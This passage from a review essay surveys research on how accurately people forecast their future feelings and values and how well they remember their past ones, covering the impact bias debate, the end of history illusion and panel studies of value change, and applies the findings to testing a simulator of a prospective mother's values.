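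People sometimes underestimate their later feelings. Wilson and Gilbert note that shoppers who have just eaten underestimate how much they will want ice cream later in the week, and addicts who have just injected heroin underestimate how much they will crave it. In these cases, the person's present state is a poor guide to a very different one. A rested woman imagining months without sleep may be in a similar position.

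### Whether the forecasters answered the same question

In a typical study, a researcher tells a student to imagine that her candidate has won an election, then asks how happy she will feel in general. After the election, the researcher asks how happy she feels in general, without mentioning the result. Levine and colleagues argue that many students take the first question to mean "how happy will you feel about the win?" because the researcher has just told them to imagine it. An accurate forecast can then look like a mistake, because the student has answered two different questions. This misreading differs from focalism, in which a student understands that the question is about her general mood but predicts it wrongly.

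Three weeks before the 2008 American presidential election, 394 students who favoured Barack Obama or John McCain predicted how happy an Obama victory would make them, on a scale from 1 to 9. Half predicted how happy they would feel in general, and half how happy they would feel about the result. The wording made almost no difference, as Obama's supporters predicted 7.43 in general and 7.50 about the result, and McCain's supporters predicted 3.01 and 3.06.

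After the election, how accurate the students' forecasts appeared depended heavily on the wording of the question. Students who reported their general happiness had overestimated the effect of the result, by 0.48 standard deviations for Obama's supporters and 1.44 for McCain's. Among those who reported how they felt about the result, McCain's supporters had been almost exactly right, and Obama's were slightly happier than they had predicted. The correlation between forecast and later feeling was 0.89 for the specific question and 0.30 for the general one. The 0.89 probably overstates how well the students forecast, because it pools the supporters of both candidates. Anyone who knew only which candidate a student favoured could have predicted much of the variation.

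Levine and colleagues also checked whether people misread the question. Of 99 students who answered the general question about a future election, 75% in one check and 81% in another said they had taken it to be about their feelings towards the result. In the first check, the students who had misread the question predicted more happiness (7.74) than those who had read it correctly (7.04).

In another experiment, 77% of the students got a lower exam grade than they had expected. Those who had answered the usual general question predicted a happiness of 4.42 after such a grade and later reported 6.36. A second group first answered two short questions that clarified the general one, one about their feelings towards the grade and one about whether it would affect their overall mood. They predicted 5.40 and reported 6.03, so the clarification cut the error from 1.94 points to 0.63.

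In a meta-analysis of 84 studies, people overestimated their later feelings by 0.80 standard deviations when researchers asked about general feelings after a delay. The overestimate was 0.37 for feelings about the event after a delay, 0.16 for general feelings immediately after the event, and −0.01 for feelings about the event immediately after it.

Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 with *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well*. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) set out and answered their objections in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*. Among other objections, Wilson and Gilbert said that the meta-analysis left out relevant studies, included experiments designed to shrink the bias, got the direction of some effects wrong and counted a two-minute pause as a "delay", although people are surely still thinking about the event then. With their corrections, the overestimate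 rises from 0.37 to 0.53 for delayed questions about the event, and from −0.01 to 0.50 for immediate ones, or to 0.35 if the disputed studies are dropped.

Levine and colleagues reply that Wilson and Gilbert recoded studies one by one without a consistent rule. They add that asking the general question after a delay still produces the larger error on the corrected figures. To test the effect of short pauses, they repeated the 1998 study in which people read about a child's death. People who had seen only a summary predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article, giving an average of 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Those who read it and answered at once reported 4.33. Readers who first answered questions such as how well written the story was reported 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video reported 2.93.

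A short distraction takes away much of the feeling, so it is defensible to count it as a delay. The immediate readers' result, though, is less favourable to Levine and colleagues than they suggest. They call the gap of 0.59 points non-significant, but it would have passed the usual threshold without their correction for multiple comparisons. People may well overestimate their feelings slightly even when those feelings are immediate.

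Wilson and Gilbert's other objection is that focalism might cause the misreading. Someone who expects an event to dominate her life will naturally take a question about her life to be about the event. The clarifying questions might then have worked by drawing students' attention away from the grade. Levine and colleagues reanalyzed their data and found little evidence for either idea. Students who rated the election as more important were not significantly more likely to misread the question, and students who had answered the clarifying questions did not expect to think less about their grade.

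Levine and colleagues make the stronger case about the experiments, in which they varied the question and kept the event the same. Their meta-analysis is weaker, because only seven studies asked about the event after a delay and seven asked about it immediately, so recoding a few studies can change the result. Under both accounts, forecasts of general feelings are still biased. The practical lesson for anyone testing a simulator is to tell the forecaster exactly what the later questionnaire will ask. Otherwise, a woman who hears "imagine you have a child; how important will security be to you?" may answer for the moments when she is thinking about the child rather than for her life in general.

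### Wrong about the level, right about the order

The scores so far concern averages. Mathieu and Gosling (2012) reanalysed the raw data from 16 studies with 1,074 participants, who forecast their feelings about an event and later reported them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?* explains their distinction between absolute and relative accuracy. Absolute accuracy is how close a forecast comes to the later feeling. Relative accuracy is whether people who expect to feel worse than others actually do. If one student expects to be devastated by an F but is only miserable, and another expects to be miserable but is only disappointed, both forecasts are wrong in absolute terms but their order is right.

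People did better on the relative measure. Gosling gives the example of an HIV clinic whose clients are generally less upset by a positive test than they expected. The clinic can't assume their forecasts are accurate, but it can use them to decide who should see a counsellor first.

Levine and colleagues report a modest average correlation of 0.28 between forecast and actual feelings. If the scores are bell-shaped, then when two people forecast different feelings, the one who expects to feel worse does feel worse about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even this correlation may not reflect insight into how the event will change people, because gloomy people tend to forecast gloom and to feel gloomy whatever happens. A forecast should therefore have to predict later feelings better than the person's present mood does, just as a simulator of values should have to beat the no-change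 baseline.

One study that did make that comparison, *Highly accurate prediction of emotions surrounding the attacks of September 11, 2001* by Doré, Meksin and colleagues, analysed surveys that 202 American adults completed in 2001, 2002, 2004 and 2011. Each time, the participants rated their sadness, fear, anger and other negative feelings about the attacks from 1 to 5 and predicted their ratings for about the time of the next survey. On sadness, fear and anger, the average forecast was 0.13 points too low over one year and 0.16 too high over seven. People who predicted stronger feelings also tended to have them, even after Doré and colleagues allowed for their present feelings and their memories of past ones, so the forecasts contained information that those two measures did not.

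But these people had already lived through the event and were predicting how their reactions to it would develop. That is more like a mother of a newborn predicting how she will feel when her child turns seven than a childless woman predicting how she would feel as a mother. The 202 were also only about a tenth of those who answered the first survey.

In *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting*, Christophe and Hansenne (2021) had 295 people choose an event already in their diaries for four weeks later, such as a grandson's first birthday or having to tell relatives about a bad diagnosis. Participants predicted how they would feel about it from 1 (extremely bad) to 10 (extremely good), and a researcher phoned within eight hours of the event to ask how they felt. The forecasts correlated with the later feelings but were too low on average (6.99 against 7.49), and the shortfall was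 larger for bad events. People therefore expected bad events to feel worse than they did, as the impact bias predicts, but they also expected good events to feel less good than they did, which goes against it. Christophe and Hansenne describe both errors as underestimating one's feelings.

They also recorded how often each person had been through such an event before, which bears on Paul's claim that people can't know an experience without having had it. Past experience did not predict the error. But they analysed signed errors, so experience could have reduced both overestimates and underestimates without the analysis detecting it. The result is therefore weak evidence that experience doesn't help.

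### Five years after the event

Most of these studies cover days or months, but the economists Reto Odermatt and Alois Stutzer used panel data from Germany in which people rated their life satisfaction every year and predicted what it would be in five years. They could therefore compare each person's forecast with that person's later answer. In a 2015 paper, they looked at people who had recently married, been widowed, lost their jobs or become disabled. They found that the forecasts contained systematic errors, partly because people did not foresee how they would adapt.

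Odermatt and Stutzer (2020), in *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest upon Biased Beliefs?*, found that moving into a purchased home was associated with higher life satisfaction, but that buyers overestimated how much of the gain would last. According to the abstract of the published version, reprinted by Neuroscience News, this was true only of buyers for whom the purchase was a main reason for moving. The sample was 800 adults, according to *Happiness From Home Buying Is Often Fleeting, Study Shows*, a news item on the website of OrthoAtlanta, a clinic.

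This research avoids part of Levine and colleagues' criticism, because the forecast and the later report both concern life satisfaction and respondents aren't first told to imagine a particular event. It also covers events that matter far more than a dormitory or an exam. But people made the forecasts about marriage, widowhood and unemployment after the event, when they already knew something of what it was like. Their forecasts for the next five years were still wrong, which suggests that missing experience isn't the only obstacle to accurate prediction. Even a woman who already had a child might misjudge how she would feel about her life when the child started school.

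### Borrowing someone else's answer

If imagination is unreliable, a person could instead ask someone who has already had the experience. Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues (2009) tested this in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*. In one experiment, women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a particular man. Their predictions were more accurate when they knew only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him than when they had information about the man himself. A second experiment, on reactions to being evaluated by another student, gave the same result. Participants still believed that information about the event would help them predict more accurately.

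Using the other woman's rating as a prediction is like using a statistical model with a sample of one. Her rating includes the effects of coping and distraction, which people leave out when they imagine an experience. But she may react differently, so her rating predicts better than imagination only if the differences between the two women cause less error than imagining does.

In the exam study, some students got a lower grade than they had expected. The means and standard errors that Levine and colleagues report are enough to roughly estimate the mean squared error of three ways of predicting each of these students' general happiness.

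| Prediction of a student's general happiness | Error with the usual question | Error with the clarified question |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own forecast | 8.5 | 4.0 |
| One random classmate's later report | About 6 | About 6 |
| The average of all the classmates' later reports | About 3 | About 3 |

When students are asked the usual question, a random classmate's report predicts a student's happiness better than her own forecast does. Once she understands the question, her forecast is better than one classmate's report. The average of many classmates' reports is the best predictor of the three, even though it contains no information about her. Badly worded questions may therefore explain part of the advantage of asking one other person, but they seem less likely to explain the advantage of asking many.

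Both 2009 experiments, however, involved brief events that undergraduates probably react to in similar ways. Reactions to parenthood vary more, so one mother's report is likely to be a much poorer guide.

### From feelings to values

People can mispredict their later feelings and still correctly predict their later values. Levine and colleagues give the example of parents who have lost a child. Years later, their general mood may be close to what it was before, and they may feel extreme distress only on the rare occasions when they think about the loss. A prediction of lasting misery would have been wrong about their mood, but that doesn't mean the parents have stopped caring about the child or about keeping their other children safe.

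People can also predict their later feelings accurately but miss a change in their values. A woman might correctly predict that she would be about as satisfied with her life after having a child as before, without foreseeing that the satisfaction would come from different things.

Focalism could plausibly distort forecasts of values as well as feelings. A woman who pictures only the baby may expect security to crowd out her other values, and forget that she will still have a job, friends and a taste for travel. People may also make the opposite error and expect too little change in their values, which psychologists call the end of history illusion.

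Immune neglect is harder to classify, because coping sometimes works by changing what a person cares about. Suppose a professor who expected to be miserable without tenure is content five years later. She may value academic success as much as ever but have found other sources of pleasure, in which case she mispredicted her feelings but not her values. Or she may have recovered because academic success no longer matters much to her, in which case she mispredicted her feelings because she mispredicted her values. Her happiness rating would be the same either way, so distinguishing the two cases requires a values questionnaire given before and after the decision.

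## How well people predict and remember changes in their own values

The end of history illusion is the belief that one's values have changed a good deal but will change little from here on. Research on it comes close to testing how well people can simulate their own future values. However, most of that research compares some people's predictions with other people's memories of their own past values, and such memories are unreliable.

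### Ten years back and ten years ahead

*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reports six studies with more than 19,000 participants aged 18 to 68, most of them visitors to the website of a popular television show. In the study of values, 2,717 adults rated how important ten Schwartz values, such as hedonism and security, were to them. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to rate the same values again, either as they would have ten years earlier ("reporters") or as they expected to ten years later ("predictors"). They measured change as the average absolute difference between the two sets of ratings, so rises and falls of the same size counted equally.

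Quoidbach and colleagues compared how much people of each age expected to change over the next decade with how much people ten years older said they had changed over the past decade. For example, 30-year-olds predicted their change between 30 and 40, and 40-year-olds reported theirs over the same ages. Comparing a 30-year-old's past decade with the same person's next decade would be unfair because people change less as they get older.

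At every age, people predicted less change in their values than people ten years older remembered. The gap narrowed with age but was still clear among people over 50. The researchers found similar gaps for personality and preferences, but the gap was widest for values when measured by regression coefficients (−0.46, compared with −0.14 for personality and −0.19 for preferences).

Quoidbach and colleagues suggest two reasons people underestimate how much their values will change. People like to think that their values are admirable and that they know themselves well, so they may be reluctant to expect change. They also find it hard to imagine how their values will change, and may take that difficulty as a sign that change is unlikely. This second explanation is close to Paul's view that a childless woman cannot imagine how a child would change her priorities. But the study asked about change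 over a decade without naming any event, so focalism had less chance to make people overestimate change.

### Faulty foresight or faulty memory

Quoidbach and colleagues did not follow anyone over time. If people remember more change than took place, a gap between predicted and reported change would appear even if the predictions were right. To check this, they used Midlife in the United States (MIDUS), a national panel study that measured the personalities of 3,808 adults in the mid-1990s and again about ten years later. They calculated how closely each pair of ratings agreed, where 1 means identical ratings.

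| Pair of personality ratings | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two real measurements, about ten years apart | 0.52 |
| Present and recalled | 0.51 |
| Present and predicted | 0.65 |

The researchers conclude that people remembered roughly the right amount of change and predicted too little. Their check suggests that memory did not greatly exaggerate the amount of personality change. But it compared different people who answered different questionnaires, and it did not measure values. It also tested only the amount of change, and a person can remember the right amount but be wrong about which traits changed.

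Measurement noise also complicates the comparison. The panel members answered about ten years apart, so chance errors on both occasions lowered the agreement between their ratings. The website visitors gave both ratings in one sitting, when an odd mood would probably affect both. If the panel's questionnaire had a test-retest reliability of 0.8, the agreement without noise would be about 0.52 / 0.8 = 0.65, which is what the predictors expected. On that assumption, the predictors were right and the reporters remembered too much change. The true reliability may be higher or lower, so this check doesn't show which group was wrong.

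A comparison of British and Chinese students also suggests that memory affects how much change people report. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, Guo and Spina (2019) asked students to rate ten Schwartz values on a nine-point scale, for today and for either ten years earlier or ten years later. Both groups anticipated almost the same amount of change (1.09 points for the British and 1.10 for the Chinese), but the British recalled 1.61 points of past change and the Chinese only 1.18. Guo and Spina argue that the past feels closer to Chinese people, who therefore infer that less has changed. It is unclear which group remembered more accurately. The students were about 20, so they were recalling their values from around age 10, which may well have changed a lot since then.

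Quoidbach and colleagues tried to rule out memory errors by asking 7,130 adults about things that are easy to remember, such as the name of their best friend and their favourite kind of music. Reporters said whether each had changed in the past ten years, and predictors said whether each would change in the next ten. Predictors again expected less change than reporters recalled. But yes-or-no answers could produce this gap even if people judge their chances of changing correctly. If each of five preferences has a 40% chance of changing, the best guess for each is "the same", so a sensible person predicts no changes even though she should expect two on average.

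Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, makes a similar point about ratings. Someone who expects her extraversion to change, but doesn't know whether it will rise or fall, does best to predict no change. Quoidbach and colleagues had partly anticipated this and asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person", or would change. Reported past change still exceeded predicted future change, but there is no measure of actual change to compare with these answers. Jarrett adds that the study of values was subject to both possible memory errors and uncertainty about direction, and that the researchers addressed neither problem there.

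Asking predictors for a range of outcomes, and scoring it with a proper scoring rule, would deal with the uncertainty about direction.

### Following the same people

Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used data from the same 2,390 members of the MIDUS panel over three waves instead of comparing different people. At the second wave, when they were 55 on average, participants rated their current lives from 0 to 10, then rated their lives ten years earlier and how they expected their lives to be in ten years. Harris and Busseri compared these answers with the ratings the same people gave of their current lives nine years before and nine years after.

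Average satisfaction barely changed over the period. Younger and middle-aged adults had expected too much improvement, while older adults had expected too much decline. Harris and Busseri concluded that most people were either accurate or expected too much change, contrary to the end of history illusion.

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalysed the data and came to the opposite conclusion. They argue that the panel's average can stay stable while each person's satisfaction changes. Using the absolute size of each person's change, they found that people had underestimated how much their life satisfaction would change. In their reply, *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, Busseri and Harris (2020) got the same result with this method, finding an average predicted change of 0.82 points and an average actual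 change of 0.97. They object that this method ignores whether people expected their lives to get better or worse.

Busseri and Harris also point out that only 36% of people predicted too little absolute change. But 26% predicted too much and 38% were accurate, so either side has a majority if the accurate people are counted with it. The gap of 0.15 points is also weak evidence of an illusion, because noise in a single question makes real change look larger than it is, and people who don't know whether their lives will get better or worse have good reason to predict small changes.

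A more useful question is whether the predictions were accurate. The averages, spreads and correlations that Harris and Busseri report are enough to calculate the mean squared error of people's forecasts and memories, and to compare both with the error from using the present rating as the estimate.

| What is estimated | Estimate | Correlation with the actual rating | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
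| Satisfaction nine years later | The person's forecast | 0.36 | 3.3 |
| Satisfaction nine years later | The present rating | 0.52 | 2.1 |
| Satisfaction nine years earlier | The person's memory | 0.39 | 3.5 |
| Satisfaction nine years earlier | The present rating | 0.46 | 2.2 |

The forecasts had about 55% more error than a baseline that assumed no change, a skill of roughly −0.55. Among people with the same present rating, the correlation between forecast and outcome was only about 0.07, so the forecasts added almost no information to that rating. People may have predicted slightly too little change, but the larger problem is that the changes they predicted mostly didn't happen.

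Participants' memories of their past satisfaction were also less accurate than their present ratings as estimates of it. The memories did contain some extra information, since recalled and actual past satisfaction correlated at about 0.24 among people with the same present rating. But participants remembered being less satisfied than they had reported at the time. On average, they remembered an improvement of 0.53 points, while their ratings rose by only 0.07 between the two waves.

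Life satisfaction is not a value, and most of these people were well past the usual age for having a first child. Harris and Busseri recommended the same kind of test for other aspects of the self, but no published study seems to have asked people to predict their own Schwartz values and then measured those values years later. HorizonBench came closest, but it covered 13 weeks and everyday preferences.

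In *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter* (2020), Foad, Maio and Hanel asked 934 people across four studies to rate their past, present and future values, but did not follow them up. Participants generally saw a bigger difference between their past and present values than between their present and future values, as Quoidbach and colleagues had found. The younger participants also expected self-transcendence, self-enhancement and openness to change all to become more important to them, although self-transcendence and self-enhancement tend to move in opposite directions when people's values really change.

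The pattern remained when Foad and colleagues adjusted for each person's average rating, so young people's forecasts of their own values would fail the consistency check that a simulator should pass. Participants over 35 did better, as they expected self-enhancement to become less important to them.

### Remembering old opinions

Asking people after an experience how it changed them avoids relying on their poor forecasts, but it works only if they remember what they were like before.

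In a 1973 experiment, Goethals and Reckman asked high school students for their views on several social issues, including bussing pupils between schools to achieve racial integration. About two weeks later, students who agreed with each other about bussing met in small groups, where someone working for the researchers argued persuasively for the opposite view. According to Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, the students moved towards the new view and remembered their original opinions as closer to their new ones than they had been.

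Jeremy Dean's *Our Secret Attitude Changes* describes students who had favoured bussing but, after a discussion, thought they had opposed it all along. They also denied that the discussion had significantly changed their minds. A control group that skipped the discussion remembered its earlier views correctly, so ordinary forgetting cannot explain the errors.

In two experiments, Wolfe and Williams asked students to rate whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, then invited back those with clear views. Some weeks later, these students read a text arguing for or against spanking, rated their belief again and tried to recall their first answer. In the first experiment, with 128 students, those whose text contradicted their original belief moved an average of 1.79 points on a nine-point scale. Judging by the answers they recalled, they thought they had moved 0.44 points, about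 a quarter as far. The second experiment, with 117 students, gave almost the same figures, 1.74 and 0.44.

Some of this movement was probably chance. The researchers had chosen students with strong first answers, and such answers tend to be less extreme the second time. In the first experiment, even students who read a text they agreed with moved 0.42 points towards the middle, and they didn't notice the change either.

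People can also fail to notice that a record of their own answers is false. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked 140 people about political issues and secretly changed some of their answers to the opposite position. The participants corrected only half of the changes, and their attitudes were still shifted a week later. This is another reason to hide a simulator's prediction from the woman it describes.

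Voters make a similar error outside the laboratory. Schoen (2011) notes that many people, when asked how they voted in the past, name the party they prefer now. Studies that rely on these memories therefore make voters look more loyal than they are.

Students and voters remembered their opinions as more stable than they were, while the MIDUS participants remembered an improvement that their ratings don't show. Wolfe and Williams describe a theory by the psychologist Michael Ross that accounts for both errors. People asked about an old attitude start from their current one and adjust it according to their beliefs about whether such things change. They remember too little change if they believe that opinions are stable, and too much if they believe that life gets better or that a course improves their skills. Guo and Spina cite students who, after taking a skills course, recalled their earlier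 skills as worse than they had rated them at the time.

Ross's theory implies that a mother's memory of how she has changed depends partly on her beliefs about motherhood and about herself. If she thinks having a child changes everything, she may remember herself at 30 as more carefree than she was. If she thinks of herself as a steady person, she may believe she always put security first.

Nearly all these experiments concern opinions that participants may not have cared much about. Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001) describe research from the 1960s in which people's answers to some political questions varied almost randomly over time, and people can't be expected to remember answers they more or less made up. They may remember deeply held values better, but that would need testing too.

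### Perceived and measured growth after trauma

Many people say that a terrible experience has made them stronger, brought them closer to others or taught them what matters in life. Psychologists call this posttraumatic growth and usually measure it with a questionnaire that asks people how much they have changed since the event, including in their priorities. *Does self-reported posttraumatic growth reflect genuine positive change?* (Frazier and colleagues, 2009) compared such answers with measurements from before the trauma.

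Researchers gave undergraduates questionnaires covering the areas in which people typically report growth, then repeated them two months later. In between, 122 of the students had a traumatic experience. These students also filled in the standard growth questionnaire, so the researchers could compare the growth each student perceived with the change in that student's scores. The two were generally unrelated. Students who perceived more growth also tended to have become more distressed, which would make sense if reporting growth is partly a way of coping.

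Measured change is noisy. If the change scores had a reliability of about a third, as in the constructed example earlier, even perfectly accurate reports of growth could not correlate with them above about 0.57. With 122 people, the study could also easily have missed a true correlation of about 0.1. It therefore cannot rule out a weak link between reported and measured growth, but a strong one should have shown up. Two months is also a short time for growth, and students who look back after five years might judge their growth more or less accurately.

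People can still grow after trauma, on average, even though their own accounts do not reliably identify who has grown. Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann (2018) combined 122 longitudinal studies, with more than 98,000 participants, that measured well-being repeatedly instead of asking people how they had changed. Self-esteem, positive relationships and a sense of mastery tended to rise after both good and bad events.

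For these reasons, asking people afterwards how much they have changed cannot replace a measurement taken before. A mother can report fairly reliably what she values now, but her memory of what she valued before the birth is unreliable. A study that first questions women after they have had children may collect their beliefs about motherhood along with their memories. A language model trained on parents' writing has probably learned the same beliefs, so its predictions could match the mothers' accounts even where both are wrong about how the women changed.

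## What panel studies find about value change after life events

Panel studies measure people's values before an event, so they don't rely on people's memory of them. They show how stable values are in ordinary years, and how much and in which direction an event changes them. A simulator would have to match those figures.

### Ordinary years

The Dutch LISS panel has surveyed a random sample of households online since 2008. In *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024) analysed answers given up to 2019 by 10,860 members aged 25 to 70. Members answered about three times on average, each time rating 34 guiding principles, such as "an exciting life", from 1 to 7. The researchers then centred the scores by subtracting each person's average rating from all of that person's scores. A centred score shows how much a value matters to someone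 relative to their other values, even if they tend to rate everything highly.

Average scores changed little. Universalism rose by 0.021 standard deviations a year and hedonism by 0.008, while stimulation and achievement each fell by 0.015. Conformity, benevolence and self-direction showed no clear overall trend. Even at universalism's rate, a change of half a standard deviation would take about 24 years. Younger adults changed fastest, coming to care more about benevolence and conformity and less about stimulation and achievement. The 34 principles don't provide scores for security, tradition or power, so this analysis cannot show whether mothers come to put security first.

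Individual scores moved much more than the averages. Lasting differences between people accounted for 45% of the variation in hedonism and 59% in conformity, with the other values in between. Two answers from the same person should therefore correlate at roughly 0.45 to 0.59, much as in the 12-year panel described earlier. Smallenbroek and Stanciu interpret the rest of the variation as change within people, but it also includes measurement noise. Hedonism, the least stable value, was measured with a single item ("a comfortable life"), and single items tend to be noisy. Steady trends specific to each person accounted for only 1% to 2% of the variation. A simulator that moved each person smoothly from present values to future ones would therefore capture little of the change in these data.

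How much of that movement is real depends on how reliable the questionnaires are over short periods, and published figures differ. Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite average correlations of 0.75 over six weeks and 0.56 over one to two years. Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, cite about 0.90 over a month and 0.60 over two years. By the earlier formula for change scores, real change makes up about 43% of the differences between people in measured change if Smallenbroek and Stanciu's figures are right, and 75% if Bardi and colleagues' are. The higher share would leave a simulator much more to predict.

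Thalmayer, Saucier and colleagues (2019), in *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood*, surveyed 864 American adults on materialism, self-interest and similar priorities up to four times, about a year apart. Over three years, people's rankings relative to one another were almost as stable as they are for personality traits. Teenagers' values are less stable. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* followed young people from 15 to 18 and found three-year correlations between 0.30 and 0.56.

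Someone without panel data might try to estimate change by comparing people of different ages. The largest recent study of this kind, *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (2025), covers 80,814 people. Setionago (2026) reports its findings for the news site PsyPost in *How your personal values change as you age*. Andrés Gvirtz of King's College London and his colleagues used a 20-question survey on *TIME* magazine's website. As in earlier research, older people put more weight on conservation and younger people on openness and self-enhancement. But questions about the same value sometimes showed opposite age differences. Within conformity, older people cared more about respect and less about behaving properly. Within benevolence, they cared more about being attuned to others' needs and less about actively helping. The 20 questions explained about 12% of the variation in age, compared with 4%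 for the four broad groups of values.

This is a reason to have a simulator predict answers to individual questions as well as scores for whole values, since a correct total can hide errors that cancel out. But the study measured each person at only one age, and comparing people of different ages can even get the direction of change wrong. In a New Zealand panel that Smallenbroek and Stanciu describe, older people rated conservation higher than younger people did, yet participants' own ratings of it fell over three years.

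### When one value moves, others move with it

Bardi and colleagues tested whether people's values change in the pattern of Schwartz's circle, an assumption behind the consistency check on the simulated mother. They ran four panel studies with three questionnaires. The table gives averages across the values in each study, and both kinds of change are measured without regard to direction.

| Participants | Interval | Correlation between waves | Change in the group's average score | Change in one person's score |
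|---|---|---|---|---|
| 811 school students, mostly in Germany | 9 months | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| 129 British university students | 1 year | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| 119 British university students | 3 months | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| 135 Australian adults aged 18 to 67 | 2 years | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.84 |

The questionnaires use different units, so the sizes of the changes can't be compared across rows, except between the two British samples. But in every study the typical person's scores changed six to eight times as much as the group average did, because students' gains and losses largely cancelled out.

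The researchers calculated how much each person's score on each value had changed, then used a statistical method to map the values by how those changes correlated. In all four studies, the map resembled Schwartz's circle. Among the school students, it differed only in that two pairs of neighbouring values had swapped places. The smaller studies differed more. Over three months, for example, British students whose stimulation scores rose tended to score lower on hedonism than before, although the theory places these values next to each other. The study of 15- to 18-year-olds also found that changes in 19 narrower values followed the same circular pattern.

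Centring could produce part of this result, because when one centred score rises, others have to fall, but Bardi and colleagues point out that centring doesn't determine which ones. A harder objection is that a passing mood could produce the same pattern. Someone who answers on a restless day may rate novelty and pleasure higher and safety lower without any lasting change. With only two waves, the studies cannot rule this out.

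The circle of ten values lets a researcher test the pattern of a simulator's predicted changes as well as their size. The researcher has the simulator predict later scores on all ten values for a few hundred women, subtracts their present scores, and correlates the predicted changes for each pair of values. The researcher then compares these 45 correlations with those from real panels. None of the women needs to have had a child, so a bad result can rule out a simulator years before their actual later scores are available.

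A good result is weaker evidence, because a simulator can get the pattern of change right but be wrong about its size or about individual people. The simulated changes can also be too alike. Among real people, the circle's two main dimensions accounted for only 33% to 36% of the variation in value changes, compared with about 20% if the ten values were unrelated. The figure would be far higher for a simulator that applied the same idea of "the cautious mother" to everyone, only more strongly to some, because everyone would move along one line. A fair comparison requires adding realistic questionnaire noise to the simulated answers, since noise lowers the figure for real people.

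### More events, more change

In the Australian study, participants also reported which of 33 events had happened to them during the two years. Each event carried points for how disruptive it usually is, from 20 for changing schools to 100 for the death of a spouse. People's points had a correlation of 0.25 with the average size of their value changes. Older people changed less, but this correlation was weaker, at −0.15.

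A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the differences between people in how much they changed. With so few participants, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.4. The points also combine very different events. A widow and a man who lost his job and moved house might have similar totals, so the result is poor evidence about any one event.

The points also didn't predict the direction of change. When the researchers tested the values one by one, only tradition changed significantly more in people with more points, and it rose in some and fell in others. Bardi and colleagues suggest that a shock may make one person more devout and lead another to give up religion. A simulator given only a measure of how eventful someone's life had been could predict a slightly larger change, but it would need information about the events themselves to predict which values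 would change and in which direction.

### Four kinds of event

Lönnqvist, Leikas and Verkasalo (2018) studied Finnish couples from pregnancy to three months after the birth. Their title, as listed in the citation database Exaly, states that new mothers' value priorities shift towards conservation values. The simulated mother in the opening example, who comes to rank security above stimulation, therefore changes in the right direction for mothers on average, but the shift may not be large enough to reverse one woman's ranking.

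Three months may also be too soon to see the full effect. In British panel data, women moved towards traditional views on how couples should divide paid work and care, but only some time after a first birth. Men's views did not change on average. *Attitudes to work and parenthood*, a Swedish panel study, found that family transitions, such as moving in with a partner or having a child, affected young adults' attitudes to parenthood and to career in opposite directions. Attitudes to work and family are narrower than basic values, however, so these studies support the Finnish result only indirectly.

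Lönnqvist and colleagues (2011) compared the values of Ingrian Finns, members of a Finnish minority in Russia, before and after they moved to Finland. In *Changes in Young Europeans' Values During the Global Financial Crisis*, Sortheix, Parker and colleagues (2019) see the result as part of a wider pattern in which threat or uncertainty makes people care more about values such as security and tradition and less about stimulation and self-direction. They report the same pattern after war and terrorism.

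Migrants are hard to follow for long. A study listed by the INPRES project followed how Ingrian Finns adapted between 2008 and 2013, starting with 225 people who were taking Finnish language courses before they moved. Six months after migration, 155 of them took part. After two years 133 did, and after three years 85, or 38% of the original group. If those who settled badly were more likely to drop out, the later averages describe the more successful migrants.

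Bardi and colleagues describe a study of Finnish adolescents and students before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The importance of security to participants rose after the attacks and later returned to its earlier level. The study compared different groups instead of following the same people, and its participants were thousands of kilometres from the attacks. The war study that Sortheix and colleagues cite concerns early adolescents. Neither study can show how fighting in a war affects a soldier's values.

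The evidence on economic crisis covers by far the most people. Sortheix and colleagues used seven rounds of the European Social Survey, from 2002 to 2014, with 54,931 people aged 16 to 35 in 16 countries. They compared answers from before and after the financial crisis that began in 2008, adjusting for age, sex, education, country and differences between survey rounds. These are the changes in standard deviations:

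| Value | Change after the crisis |
|---|---|
| Benevolence | +0.25 |
| Tradition | +0.08 |
| Security | +0.06 |
| Conformity | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Universalism | 0.00 |
| Achievement, power | −0.06 each (not significant in a second model) |
| Stimulation | −0.06 |
| Hedonism | −0.08 |
| Self-direction | −0.10 |

Most of the changes in the table fit the circular model of values, with conservation values rising and openness values falling. Most are also tiny. The 0.06 rise for security means the average person after the crisis cared more about security than roughly 52% of people did before it. For benevolence, the figure is about 60%.

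The size of the change also depended on the country. Self-direction fell by 0.14 where governments spent little on social welfare and by 0.03 where they spent a lot. A simulator therefore needs information about the country as well as the fact that a young person lived through a financial crisis. In low-spending countries, power, achievement and conformity rose sharply just after the crisis and then fell back, while the changes in security, tradition and benevolence seem to have lasted.

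However, this was not a panel study, because each round surveyed new people. It shows that young Europeans after the crisis held somewhat different values from young Europeans before it, but it cannot show how any individual changed, which is the information a simulator of individuals needs.

### Testing the meta-analysis

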